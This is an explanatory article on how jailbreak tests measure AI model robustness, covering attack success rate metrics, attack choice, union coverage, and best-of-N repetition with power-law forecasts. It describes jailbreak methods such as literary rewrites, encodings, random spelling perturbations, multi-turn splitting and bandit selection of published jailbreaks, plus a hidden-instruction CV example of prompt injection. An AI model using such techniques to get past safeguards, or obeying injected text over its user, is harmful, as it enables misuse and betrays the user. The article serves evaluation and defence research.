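# Jailbreak testing: how the choice and strength of attacks changes measured robustness

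## What does a jailbreak test measure, and what is elicitation strength?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. In a jailbreak test, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests, disguising the requests or pressing the model to answer, and count how often it complies. Developers, governments and academics read the count as a measure of robustness, meaning how well the model's safeguards hold up against attempts to get around them.

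Developers train a model to refuse some requests only after it has learned to predict text, mostly from the internet. That earlier training also gives the model abilities that its developer would rather not offer to everyone. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual next steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer uses those predictions as a reward for the first model. Where people prefer a refusal, the model learns to refuse. The model usually keeps the underlying knowledge, and a request in a form that the safety training did not cover can still elicit it.

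Large developers now put further safeguards around the trained model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses and block those that look dangerous. Elsewhere, Anthropic also lists access controls and offline monitoring, and OpenAI layers its safeguards similarly. This approach is usually called defence in depth, a term the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also uses. Any one layer may fail, but developers hope that the layers will not all fail on the same request.

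A tester therefore has to state whether the target is the model alone or the model with its filters. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards for the public and Claude Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards for selected partners, so one success rate could not describe both.

### From a goal to a success rate

A test starts from a goal, which is one harmful request that the tester tries to get answered, such as a request for help building a phishing website. Papers also call the goal a "behaviour", "seed" or "base prompt". *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to standardise these tests, contains 510 goals, chosen with guidance from the usage policies of four AI companies. The tester then applies an attack, a method for rewriting, wrapping or repeating the goal to try to make the target comply.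 Some attacks set the request inside a story, some encode it, and some append a string of characters found by a search algorithm. All the attacks in one test make up its attack set.

The target responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The judge has to check the response against the original goal, because a target can comply with the rewritten prompt and still give the attacker nothing useful.

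Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put these steps into notation. In the simplest case, with one attack and one response per goal, the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

where $P_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ goals, $\tau$ is the attack, $L$ is the target, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With 200 goals and 30 successes, the ASR is 15%.

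As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the name "attack success rate" is misleading. It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but the figure is normally the share of goals achieved. Some studies use a different denominator. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) divides by the number of conversations, while *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides by the number of attempts and counts a success only when at least four of five judges call the result harmful.

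The ASR can change a good deal depending on whether it is calculated over responses or goals. Suppose a tester sends each of 100 goals ten times and gets 40 harmful responses, which fall on 20 of the goals. The ASR is 4% of responses, or 20% of goals. In the red-team study, one family of fixed disguises drew 80 harmful completions from Claude Opus 4.8 in roughly 50,000 attempts, a rate of 0.17%. A reader cannot tell from that rate alone how many different goals produced the 80 completions.

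The score also depends on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the same repeated requests scored 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model assessed the answers.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Some of the best evidence on attack strength comes from work that also covers a related problem, prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's restrictions, whereas a prompt injection usually comes from a third party who hides instructions in data that the model will read for someone else.

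David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line of text in their CV that tells the model to approve it. This can work because a language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions to follow and text to assess.

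Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. NIST calls the CV case "indirect" prompt injection and also defines a "direct" kind, in which the user overrides the application designer's instructions, so the term can overlap with jailbreaking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for attacks that turn the system against its user's intent, which is a more convenient way to distinguish it from jailbreaking.

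A successful jailbreak gets help the model is supposed to refuse, while a successful prompt injection tends to leak the user's data or trigger an action the user never asked for. Injections are often easier to score, because a tester can check whether, for example, the agent deleted a file. But testing is much the same for both, since someone searches for text that makes the system misbehave and the result depends on how well they search. Nasr and colleagues treat the two as a single problem and used the same general attack methods to test defences against both.

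### Elicitation strength

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate has a clear meaning only relative to a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals matter, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Elicitation strength, which concerns those conditions, is how hard a tester tries to draw out harmful behaviour. It includes the variety of attacks, the number of attempts, how much the attacker adapts, and the attacker's access, skill and computing power. Two testers with the same goals, judge and target can report very different success rates even if they differ only in elicitation strength.

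The variety of attacks is the easiest component to see. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with one judge and one set of test software, and success rates ranged from 0% to 94%. Six attacks never succeeded, so a tester who used only those six would have reported that the model resisted every attack. The number of attempts also matters because most models generate text with some randomness, so a request that fails once may succeed on a later attempt.

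Attacks can be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, whatever the target does; a typical example is a list of prompts that worked on last year's models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular target or defence, tries something, and revises it based on the result until the attack works or the budget runs out. The budget may be queries, computing power, money or hours, and it can be large. According to figures from Nasr and colleagues, a well-known automated method from 2023 makes about 250,000 queries to optimise one short string.

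Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks separates two kinds of skill, expertise in the harmful field (here, hacking) and expertise in manipulating language models. Anthropic notes that a finding may score high on one and low on the other. An experienced jailbreaker who knows no chemistry may get a model to answer a chemistry question but be unable to tell whether the answer is correct.

Access determines which attacks are possible in the first place. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

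- **Full access to the internals ("white-box").** The attacker can read the model's parameters, watch its internal states and compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would make a harmful answer more or less likely.
- **Output scores only.** The attacker cannot look inside, but sees the score the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).
- **Text only.** The attacker sees the finished response, like an ordinary user of a chatbot.

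In practice, access to scores gives an attacker feedback on near misses. Suppose a change of wording raises the chance of a compliant answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. An attacker with scores can detect this progress and build on it, while one who sees only text will almost certainly get identical refusals before and after the change.

These levels of access are not fully separate. NIST notes that an attack developed with full access to an openly released model sometimes works on a closed one. More access also doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Nasr and colleagues found current gradient-based methods unreliable on language models and generally recommend working on the text directly.

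### Typical attacks and determined attackers

People tend to want a success rate to show both how often typical attacks succeed and whether a determined attacker can succeed at all.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are good evidence about typical attacks, or at least about attacks like the ones in OpenAI's collection. They don't show whether a skilled team with a month to work would get through, which is what an official worried about one capable group will mostly care about.

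The difference is between an average and a maximum. Write $s(a,g)=1$ if attack $a$ gets goal $g$ answered, and $0$ if it does not. The typical success rate is an average of $s$ over the attacks that people actually use. A determined attacker needs only one attack that works, so what counts for them is the maximum of $s$ over $\mathcal{A}$, the set of all attacks within their means. The tester has tried some smaller set $A$ drawn from $\mathcal{A}$, and

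$$\max_{a\in A} s(a,g)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(a,g)$$

since adding attacks to a set can never lower its maximum. Averaged over the goals, the left-hand side is the union coverage of the attack set, the share of goals on which at least one attack succeeds. It is a lower bound on worst-case vulnerability. The ASR of any single attack in the set is a looser lower bound still. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found as much even within one family of attacks, where the best single configuration missed goals that other variants reached.

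If the judge is right, one success settles the worst-case question for that goal, but a failure rules out only that attack, or only that one attempt at it. Repeated trials can help estimate the typical rate. If an attack fails in 300 independent trials, the tester can be about 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 1%. Those 300 failures are very little evidence about an attack of another kind, as the spread from 0% to 94% on GPT-5.1 illustrates.

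Testers cannot try every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ such strings, while a common estimate for the number of particles is about $10^{80}$, and real prompts are much longer than 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can at most show that strong attempts to break it failed.

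Che and colleagues tried another way to estimate the worst case, by changing the model itself. They took versions of a small Llama 3 model that various methods had trained to "unlearn" hazardous biology, and attacked them both through prompts and by altering their internals. Before any attack, one version answered 24% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, about what guessing would give. The best prompt-based attack raised that to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%, about the same as the original model's 70%. An evaluator who used only prompts would have thought that most of the knowledge was gone.

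In their experiments, retraining the model generally recovered more than the best prompt did, so the amount retraining recovers can serve as a cautious estimate of what unseen prompts might achieve. This pattern comes from one set of experiments, so the estimate is not a true upper bound. Retraining also requires access to the weights, and it may overstate the danger because some of what it recovers may not be recoverable by any prompt.

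A successful jailbreak shows only that the attacker obtained that particular output. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and put export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Anthropic then suspended both models for all users. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, the day after the controls ended. Anthropic says the bypass had produced a number of software vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit, all of which weaker models could also produce. It classes such cases as minor and is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are single reusable techniques that unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

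With enough effort, attackers may be able to find universal jailbreaks for any model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing the safeguards of most of the leading labs, Davies reports success against every frontier model, though the attacks had become much harder to find. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible for any model. If a determined attacker can always succeed, testing whether a system can be jailbroken won't distinguish it from others, and it is more useful to measure how much skill, time and money success takes.

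There is some disagreement about how much credit a defence should get for being expensive to break. Anthropic counts the high cost of breaking Fable 5 as real protection. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, and do not regard a defence as truly secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. Each position seems reasonable for a different kind of attacker, because needing a day on a cluster would stop most casual misusers but hardly inconvenience a state.

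### The other meaning of elicitation

AI evaluators also use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's best abilities when no safeguard is blocking them. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as better prompts, access to software tools, and generating several answers and keeping the best. According to AISI, these can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In July 2026 AISI reported that allowing an AI agent to use more computing power during a test also changes its measured capability.

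A capability tester has to get good results from a model that is not yet using a good method for the task, while a jailbreak tester has to get past safeguards. Both see only the behavior they manage to elicit, so a weak attempt makes the model look less capable or less vulnerable than it is. A serious misuse test often needs both kinds of elicitation, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards still has to get competent work out of the model.

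## How much does the result change when different attacks are chosen?

An invented example shows how the choice of attacks alone can change the result. A tester tries four attacks once on each of ten goals, using the same target and judge throughout.

| Attack | Goals on which it succeeds | ASR (share of goals) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 20% |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 30% |
| C | none | 0% |
| D | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 50% |

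The mean ASR of the four attacks is 25%, and the best single attack, D, scores 50%. Union coverage is 90%, since at least one attack succeeds on every goal except goal 10. If the tester had not known about D, the mean would be 16.7%, the best attack would score 30%, and union coverage would be 40%. Judged by union coverage, missing that one attack would make the model seem to have less than half as many weaknesses.

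With $s(a,g)=1$ when attack $a$ succeeds on goal $g$, as before, and $n$ goals, the three summaries are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{|A|\,n}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{g}s(a,g),\qquad \text{best}=\max_{a\in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}s(a,g),\qquad \text{union}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\max_{a\in A}s(a,g)$$

The best-attack score is found by averaging each attack's results over the goals and taking the highest average. Union coverage uses the best result on each goal, whichever attack produced it. The best-attack score is therefore at least as high as the mean across attacks and never higher than union coverage.

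Each summary describes a different attacker. The mean is the expected success rate of someone who picks an attack from the list at random. The best-attack figure describes someone who already knows which attack works best on this model and uses it for every goal. Union coverage describes someone who keeps trying attacks on a goal until one works, and who can recognise a useful answer.

The mean depends heavily on which attacks are on the list. Adding ten more attacks as useless as C would cut it from 25% to about 7%, while the other two figures would stay the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, counting the unmodified requests as a ninth case alongside eight attacks lowered one average from 26.8% to 24.7%. A simple mean also gives every attack equal weight, although real attackers are unlikely to use them all equally often. If four attackers in five used C and the fifth used D,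 the expected success rate in the example would be 10%.

Comparing the result of one study's best attack with another study's mean result is a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

### The same models under different attacks

Real models show differences at least as large as those in the example. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) took harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety test from the AI consortium MLCommons, and used a language model to rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles. The rewrites kept the harmful aim but hid it in a text the target model had to interpret, such as a theological dispute or an administrative document. Across 31 models, 3.84% of responses to the original requests were unsafe, compared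 with 55.75% of responses to the rewrites. The rates for the five styles ranged from 36.8% to 64.7%.

Galisai and colleagues attribute this to two weaknesses in safety training. Models learn to refuse requests that resemble the harmful examples in their training, and an unusual style makes a request less like those examples. The interpretive task also gives the model a second objective, finishing the analysis, which competes with refusing. Attack success rates ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Differences that large could hardly appear on the plain requests, where the average rate was 3.84%.

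The judging may have inflated the jump. Galisai and colleagues told their three judge models to mark a response as unsafe whenever they were uncertain, and the published judging prompt includes the response but not the request. Long interpretations of a sinister text are probably borderline more often than short refusals are. Still, only a very large judging error could account for a gap of more than 50 points.

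*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the absolute success rates are out of date, but the study is useful because it put many kinds of attack through the same test. On Llama 3, a well-known role-play prompt copied from the internet never succeeded, while a random search that started from a hand-written template succeeded on 88% of questions. The mean success rate across all 17 attacks was 29%.

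With no attack, Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions, so the average attack did worse than asking plainly. This baseline is high partly because some questions were mild. Plain requests nearly always worked in some of the milder categories but rarely worked for illegal activities. Chu and colleagues also suggest that strongly trained models recognise jailbreak text and refuse because of it. If so, an easily recognised attack can make a request less likely to succeed.

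An attack's success rate on one model was a poor predictor of its success rate on another. The role-play prompt failed on every question with Llama 3 but succeeded on 99% of them with GPT-3.5 and all of them with DeepSeek-V3. Translating the questions into Zulu worked 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 but 4% on ChatGLM3, a smaller model that may not have understood the translations.

The ratio between the success rates of strong and weak attacks can be even larger on recent models. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study that measured a success rate of only 0.17% for fixed disguises against Claude Opus 4.8, also tested three other families of attack on that model. One-shot persuasion succeeded in 3.00% of attempts, repeated rewriting in 7.66%, and a branching search over candidate prompts in 8.52%, which is fifty times the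 rate for fixed disguises.

Franco's results also show that the gap between two models depends on the attack. Persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1, an eighteenfold increase. With the branching search, the rates were 5.02% and 8.75%, less than a twofold increase. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which makes the exact ratios uncertain. But as Franco points out, a stronger attacker should have helped both kinds of attack about equally, so it probably doesn't explain why the ratios differ so much.

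### Attackers who learn which jailbreak to use

The mean result over a set of attacks describes an attacker who chooses among them at random, but attackers can keep track of what works. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) studied how well a non-expert could choose from 70 published jailbreaks. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who doesn't know which slot machine in a row pays best. For each request, the attacker picks a jailbreak, sees whether it works, and becomes more likely to pick those that have worked so far.

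Shukla and colleagues trained their jailbreak-selection algorithms on 9,036 requests and tested them on 1,239 new ones. Trying every jailbreak on every training request would have taken more than 600,000 queries per model, but the algorithms needed only one query per request. On average across 15 open-weight models, the best algorithm beat random choice by 37 percentage points, using one jailbreak per request. In the ten-goal example, this is like moving from the mean to near the best attack.

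When the attacker could try five different jailbreaks on each request, the average success rate reached 97%. This measure is closer to union coverage. The researchers set the models to give the same response to the same prompt every time, so the extra successes came from the variety of attacks rather than from luck on repeated tries.

A jailbreak that works well in general can do poorly on a particular model. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a jailbreak that ranked among the strongest across all the models succeeded on only 6% of requests. One of the learning algorithms reached 49% by finding jailbreaks that suited this model.

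Shukla and colleagues then removed the strongest jailbreaks, ranked by their average success across the 15 models. When they had removed the top 60 and only the ten worst were left, choosing at random succeeded about 20% of the time, but several of the algorithms still succeeded about 50% of the time. This is probably because a jailbreak with a low average can still work well on one or two models, and an attacker who learns on a specific model will find the ones that work on it.

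The models complied with about 44% of these requests with no jailbreak at all, so the 50% is an increase of only about six percentage points. The 20% is more worrying for a tester, because someone who averaged over a weak pool of jailbreaks would have reported less than half the rate for plain requests.

Most of these results come from open models running without extra filters. In a small trial on Grok, xAI's commercial model, preferences learned on a Llama model gave a success rate of 21%. That rate varied considerably with the settings and even the time of day.

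### Defences and the attacks they were built for

The choice of attacks matters just as much when testing a defence. Many defences that screen or alter the input were designed for one kind of attack, in which a search algorithm adds a string of near-gibberish to the request. These strings look very unlike normal text, so a filter can block them by measuring how improbable a prompt is according to a language model (its perplexity). They also tend to stop working when a few characters change, so SmoothLLM, a published defence, randomly alters several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the results. SmoothLLM reported attack success rates below 1% for gibberish strings.

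*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested six such defences with semantic attacks, which are fluent requests that rely on a persona, a story or a hypothetical. A role-play prompt has no odd string to detect, and a few typos don't change its meaning. The audit ran 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open-weight models. On average, 13.33% of conversations ended in a successful jailbreak with no defence, compared with 10.66% to 16.00% depending on which of the five single-prompt defences was in place. The perplexity detector flagged nothing in 3,000 trials.

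The success rate went up in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. The largest increase was from 24% to 38%, with SmoothLLM on Phi-4. The auditors suggest that SmoothLLM's random typos left the request intact but disturbed the wording that the model had learned to refuse. Some of the other increases are probably noise, such as Gemma 4's rise from 0% to 5% with a perplexity filter, which can only block a prompt or let it through.

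Changing the type of attack affected the results much more than changing the defence. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts when it had no defence. When the auditors spread the harmful request over four turns, the attack succeeded in 75.7% of conversations, even though a monitor built for this kind of attack was running. The auditors did not adapt their prompts to the defences, so their figures are weak evidence of how a more determined attacker would fare.

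Chu and colleagues found that results for a different defence also depended on the attack. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, cut the average success rate of their strongest attack across models from 87% to 0%. But it only cut the success rate of a branching search, which writes new prompts for each question, from 65% to 59%. Testing Prompt-Guard only on attacks built from well-known templates would have made it look almost perfect.

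### One attack is a family of variants

Most attacks have settings, such as the code used to encode a request, or the number of rounds and the instructions given to the rewriting model when an attack rewrites a request repeatedly. Papers often report only the result from the setting that worked best, and later papers then use that result as the attack's strength.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes two measures to report alongside the best result. The first, the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM), shows how far the best variant stands above the average one:

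$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

The VSM is 0 when all variants do equally well and approaches 1 when one variant works and nearly all the others fail. If A to D in the ten-goal example were four settings of one attack, the VSM would be $(50-25)/50=0.5$. The second measure is the union coverage of a single attack's variants.

The paper tests both measures on small open models with 100 goals from HarmBench. One attack, tested in nine configurations, rewrites the request over several rounds. The other, tested in 36 configurations, teaches the model a code and then sends the request in it.

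| Attack and target | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Union coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

The best encoding variant on Mistral-7B had an 81% success rate, about five times the average across variants, so that figure would greatly overstate what an attacker using an arbitrary setting could expect. It also understates the model's exposure, because at least one variant succeeded on each of the 100 goals.

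How much the union adds depends on whether the variants succeed on the same goals. On Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions for the rewriting attack scored 53%, 55% and 69% when given three rounds. If their successes had overlapped completely, the union would have been 69%. If they had been statistically independent, it would have been

$$1-(0.47\times 0.45\times 0.31)\approx 93\%$$

The actual figure was 88%, so the variants overlapped somewhat, but trying another set of instructions was nearly as good as an independent attempt at the goal. Readers cannot work this out from the three success rates alone, so the tester has to publish which goals each variant reached.

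*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* argues that the union describes what an attacker can do better than the best result does, because an attacker is free to use several variants. The paper accepts that the best result is meaningful, and some researchers would say it is the right one to report. The union seems the better choice for anyone worried about a persistent attacker. The case for VSM is weaker, because the measure depends on how many ineffective variants the tester includes. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 encoding variants never succeeded. Dropping them would triple the mean and lower the VSM from 0.84 to about 0.52, without changing the best result or the union.

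Union coverage counts a goal as achieved if any of the 36 variants succeeds, so each goal gets 36 chances. If the target's responses are partly random, repeating a single variant 36 times would also have produced some of the extra coverage.

### How selecting attacks can mislead in both directions

Many testers start with attacks they already know, and developers usually know them too. If developers have trained a model to refuse anything that resembles a famous jailbreak, a test made up of famous jailbreaks will overstate the model's robustness to other attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with attacks from published and community sources. Three of the larger models gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. The possible reasons Maple and colleagues list include genuine robustness, errors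 by the judge, and models refusing prompts because they looked like jailbreaks rather than because of the harmful requests inside them.

The opposite error is to keep only attacks that have already worked on the target. Suppose the tester in the ten-goal example drops every attack that scored below 30%. Only B and D remain, and the mean rises from 25% to 40%, which is far higher than an average attack achieves. Union coverage falls from 90% to 80%, because only A reached goal 1, so the test also understates the model's total exposure.

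Picking the attack with the highest score also exaggerates that attack's strength. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries them all on ten goals with independent results, there is about a 77% chance that at least one will score 30% or more through luck. The tester can correct for this by using one set of goals to choose attacks and another to score them, as Shukla and colleagues did with their practice and test requests.

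Fresh goals don't help with a comparison between models if the attacks were developed on only one of them. Chu and colleagues found GPT-3.5, Vicuna and DeepSeek-V3 the most vulnerable across their question categories. They note that most of the attacks they examined were originally aimed at OpenAI's models, and they describe Vicuna and DeepSeek-V3 as having been trained on ChatGPT's output. The remaining models may therefore seem safer partly because people had put little effort into attacking them.

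## How does the number of attempts change the success rate?

Because a model's responses are partly random, an attacker can gain from simply trying again, and a short formula shows by how much.

Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a goal succeeds. Each attempt then fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and the probability of at least one success is

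$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. For small $p$, an attacker needs about $0.7/p$ attempts for an even chance of success and $3/p$ for a 95% chance. If attempts at a goal succeed once in 10,000 times, an attacker needs about 7,000 attempts for an even chance, which is fewer than some researchers send in a single test.

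One-shot ASR scores one response per goal. Best-of-K ASR counts a goal as achieved if at least one of $K$ responses succeeds. If goal $i$ has a success probability of $p_i$, the expected best-of-K ASR over $n$ goals is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

and with $K=1$ this is just the average of the $p_i$.

### How equal one-shot rates can hide different risks

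Two models with the same attack success rate (ASR) on a single attempt can have very different rates after many attempts. Each row of this table describes a hypothetical model tested on 100 goals, with an average success probability of 1% per attempt.

| Success probabilities across the 100 goals | One-shot ASR | Best-of-10 ASR | Best-of-100 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
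| Ten goals have a 10% chance, the rest have none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One goal always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The model in the first row will help with nearly anything if someone asks a few hundred times, while the model in the last row has one gap that its developer could probably find and fix.

For a given one-shot ASR, best-of-K ASR is highest when every goal has the same success probability. Putting a published one-shot ASR into the formula therefore gives an upper limit. The actual best-of-K ASR could be anywhere from the one-shot rate to that limit, and only per-goal results can narrow the range.

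A defence that stops more attempts can still fail on more goals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Depth, Not Breadth*, testing the open model Gemma 2 9B on 100 goals with 100 attempts at each. One defence, which has the model assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. Another, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%, so it let through about twenty times as many. But the 440 or so attempts that got past the classifier fell on 10 goals, while the 20 or so that got past the self-assessment fell on 12.

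The spread of success probabilities across requests can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, of two Llama 2 models. One-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

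### Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response

Published comparisons sometimes mix the two measures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues tested their own jailbreak and a well-known rival on Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues' method left the request unchanged and sampled eight responses under each of 49 randomness settings, for a total of 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge ruled on that one. The rival method spent 500 steps searching for a string to append to the request, then got one response per goal. Huang and colleagues' method scored 89% and the rival scored 31%, so they concluded that theirs was more effective.

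A goal with a 1% chance of success per response would be counted as achieved 98% of the time under the first procedure, so repetition might account for most of the difference. The numbers don't show that the rival was better either. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would score the rival on the best of 392 strings from its own search.

They also tested repetition without any jailbreak, sending each of the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a very high temperature. For 83% of the questions, at least one response succeeded. Chu and colleagues had reached 31% on this model by asking once and 88% with the best of their 17 attacks, while most of the other attacks stayed below 60%.

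The 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, because the two studies used different judges. Some of the questions were also mild, and every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. It is still useful as a baseline for method, because a jailbreak scored on its best of K responses should have to beat the plain request sent K times.

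### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) turned repetition itself into an attack. The software makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends it to the target, and uses a classifier to check whether the response is harmful. It repeats this until the classifier flags a response or it has made $N$ attempts. Each attempt is independent, so the attacker needs no skill and no second model to write prompts.

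Hughes and colleagues tested the Best-of-N attack on 159 goals from HarmBench and reviewed the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the attack's success rates were 50% and 89%.

Randomly changing the request between attempts raised the success rate well above what repetition alone achieved. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 attempts with random changes succeeded on 24% of goals, about 3.5 times as many as 500 plain repeats. Varying the request was often enough for the attack to work even with little randomness from the model itself. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of that randomness, the success rate fell by 1 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

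The success rates rose in a regular way, close to a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}_N)=a\,N^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between models. The left-hand side is zero when the ASR is 100% and grows as the ASR falls. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by $10^b$. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a $b$ of about 0.28. With that value, the attack should succeed on about 62% of goals after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000.

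If the law holds, a tester can forecast the results of a large experiment from a small one. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs.

### Why success follows something like a power law

The power law is puzzling at first because the probability of failing on a single goal should fall exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that all $K$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^K$, which shrinks by the same factor with each attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and confirmed that individual goals behave this way.

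Their explanation is that a few very hard goals slow the average down. After $K$ attempts, the goals with success probabilities well above $1/K$ have nearly all given way, and most of those still standing have probabilities below about $1/K$. Suppose the density of goals near $p=0$ is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$. Then the share still standing is roughly

$$\int_0^{1/K} C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp=\frac{C}{b}\,K^{-b}$$

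which is a power law with exponent $b$. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this shape near zero always produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, nothing else does. In the simplest case, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals still standing after $K$ attempts is exactly $1/(K+1)$.

This also explains an exception in the original data. The success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law because the attacks achieved every goal within the attempts allowed, and no extremely hard goals were left to slow the rise.

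The exponent therefore depends on the list of goals as well as on the model. If a tester removed the hardest goals, the curve would climb faster even though the model hadn't changed. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose goals with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to improve the forecasts. A simple forecast puts the observed success rate for each goal into $1-(1-p)^K$. If all 100 attempts at a goal fail, this method sets its $p$ to zero and predicts that no attempt will ever succeed, so the forecast is too low.

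Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the results for all the goals together. If the tester has made $m$ attempts per goal, the forecast for a larger number $K$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

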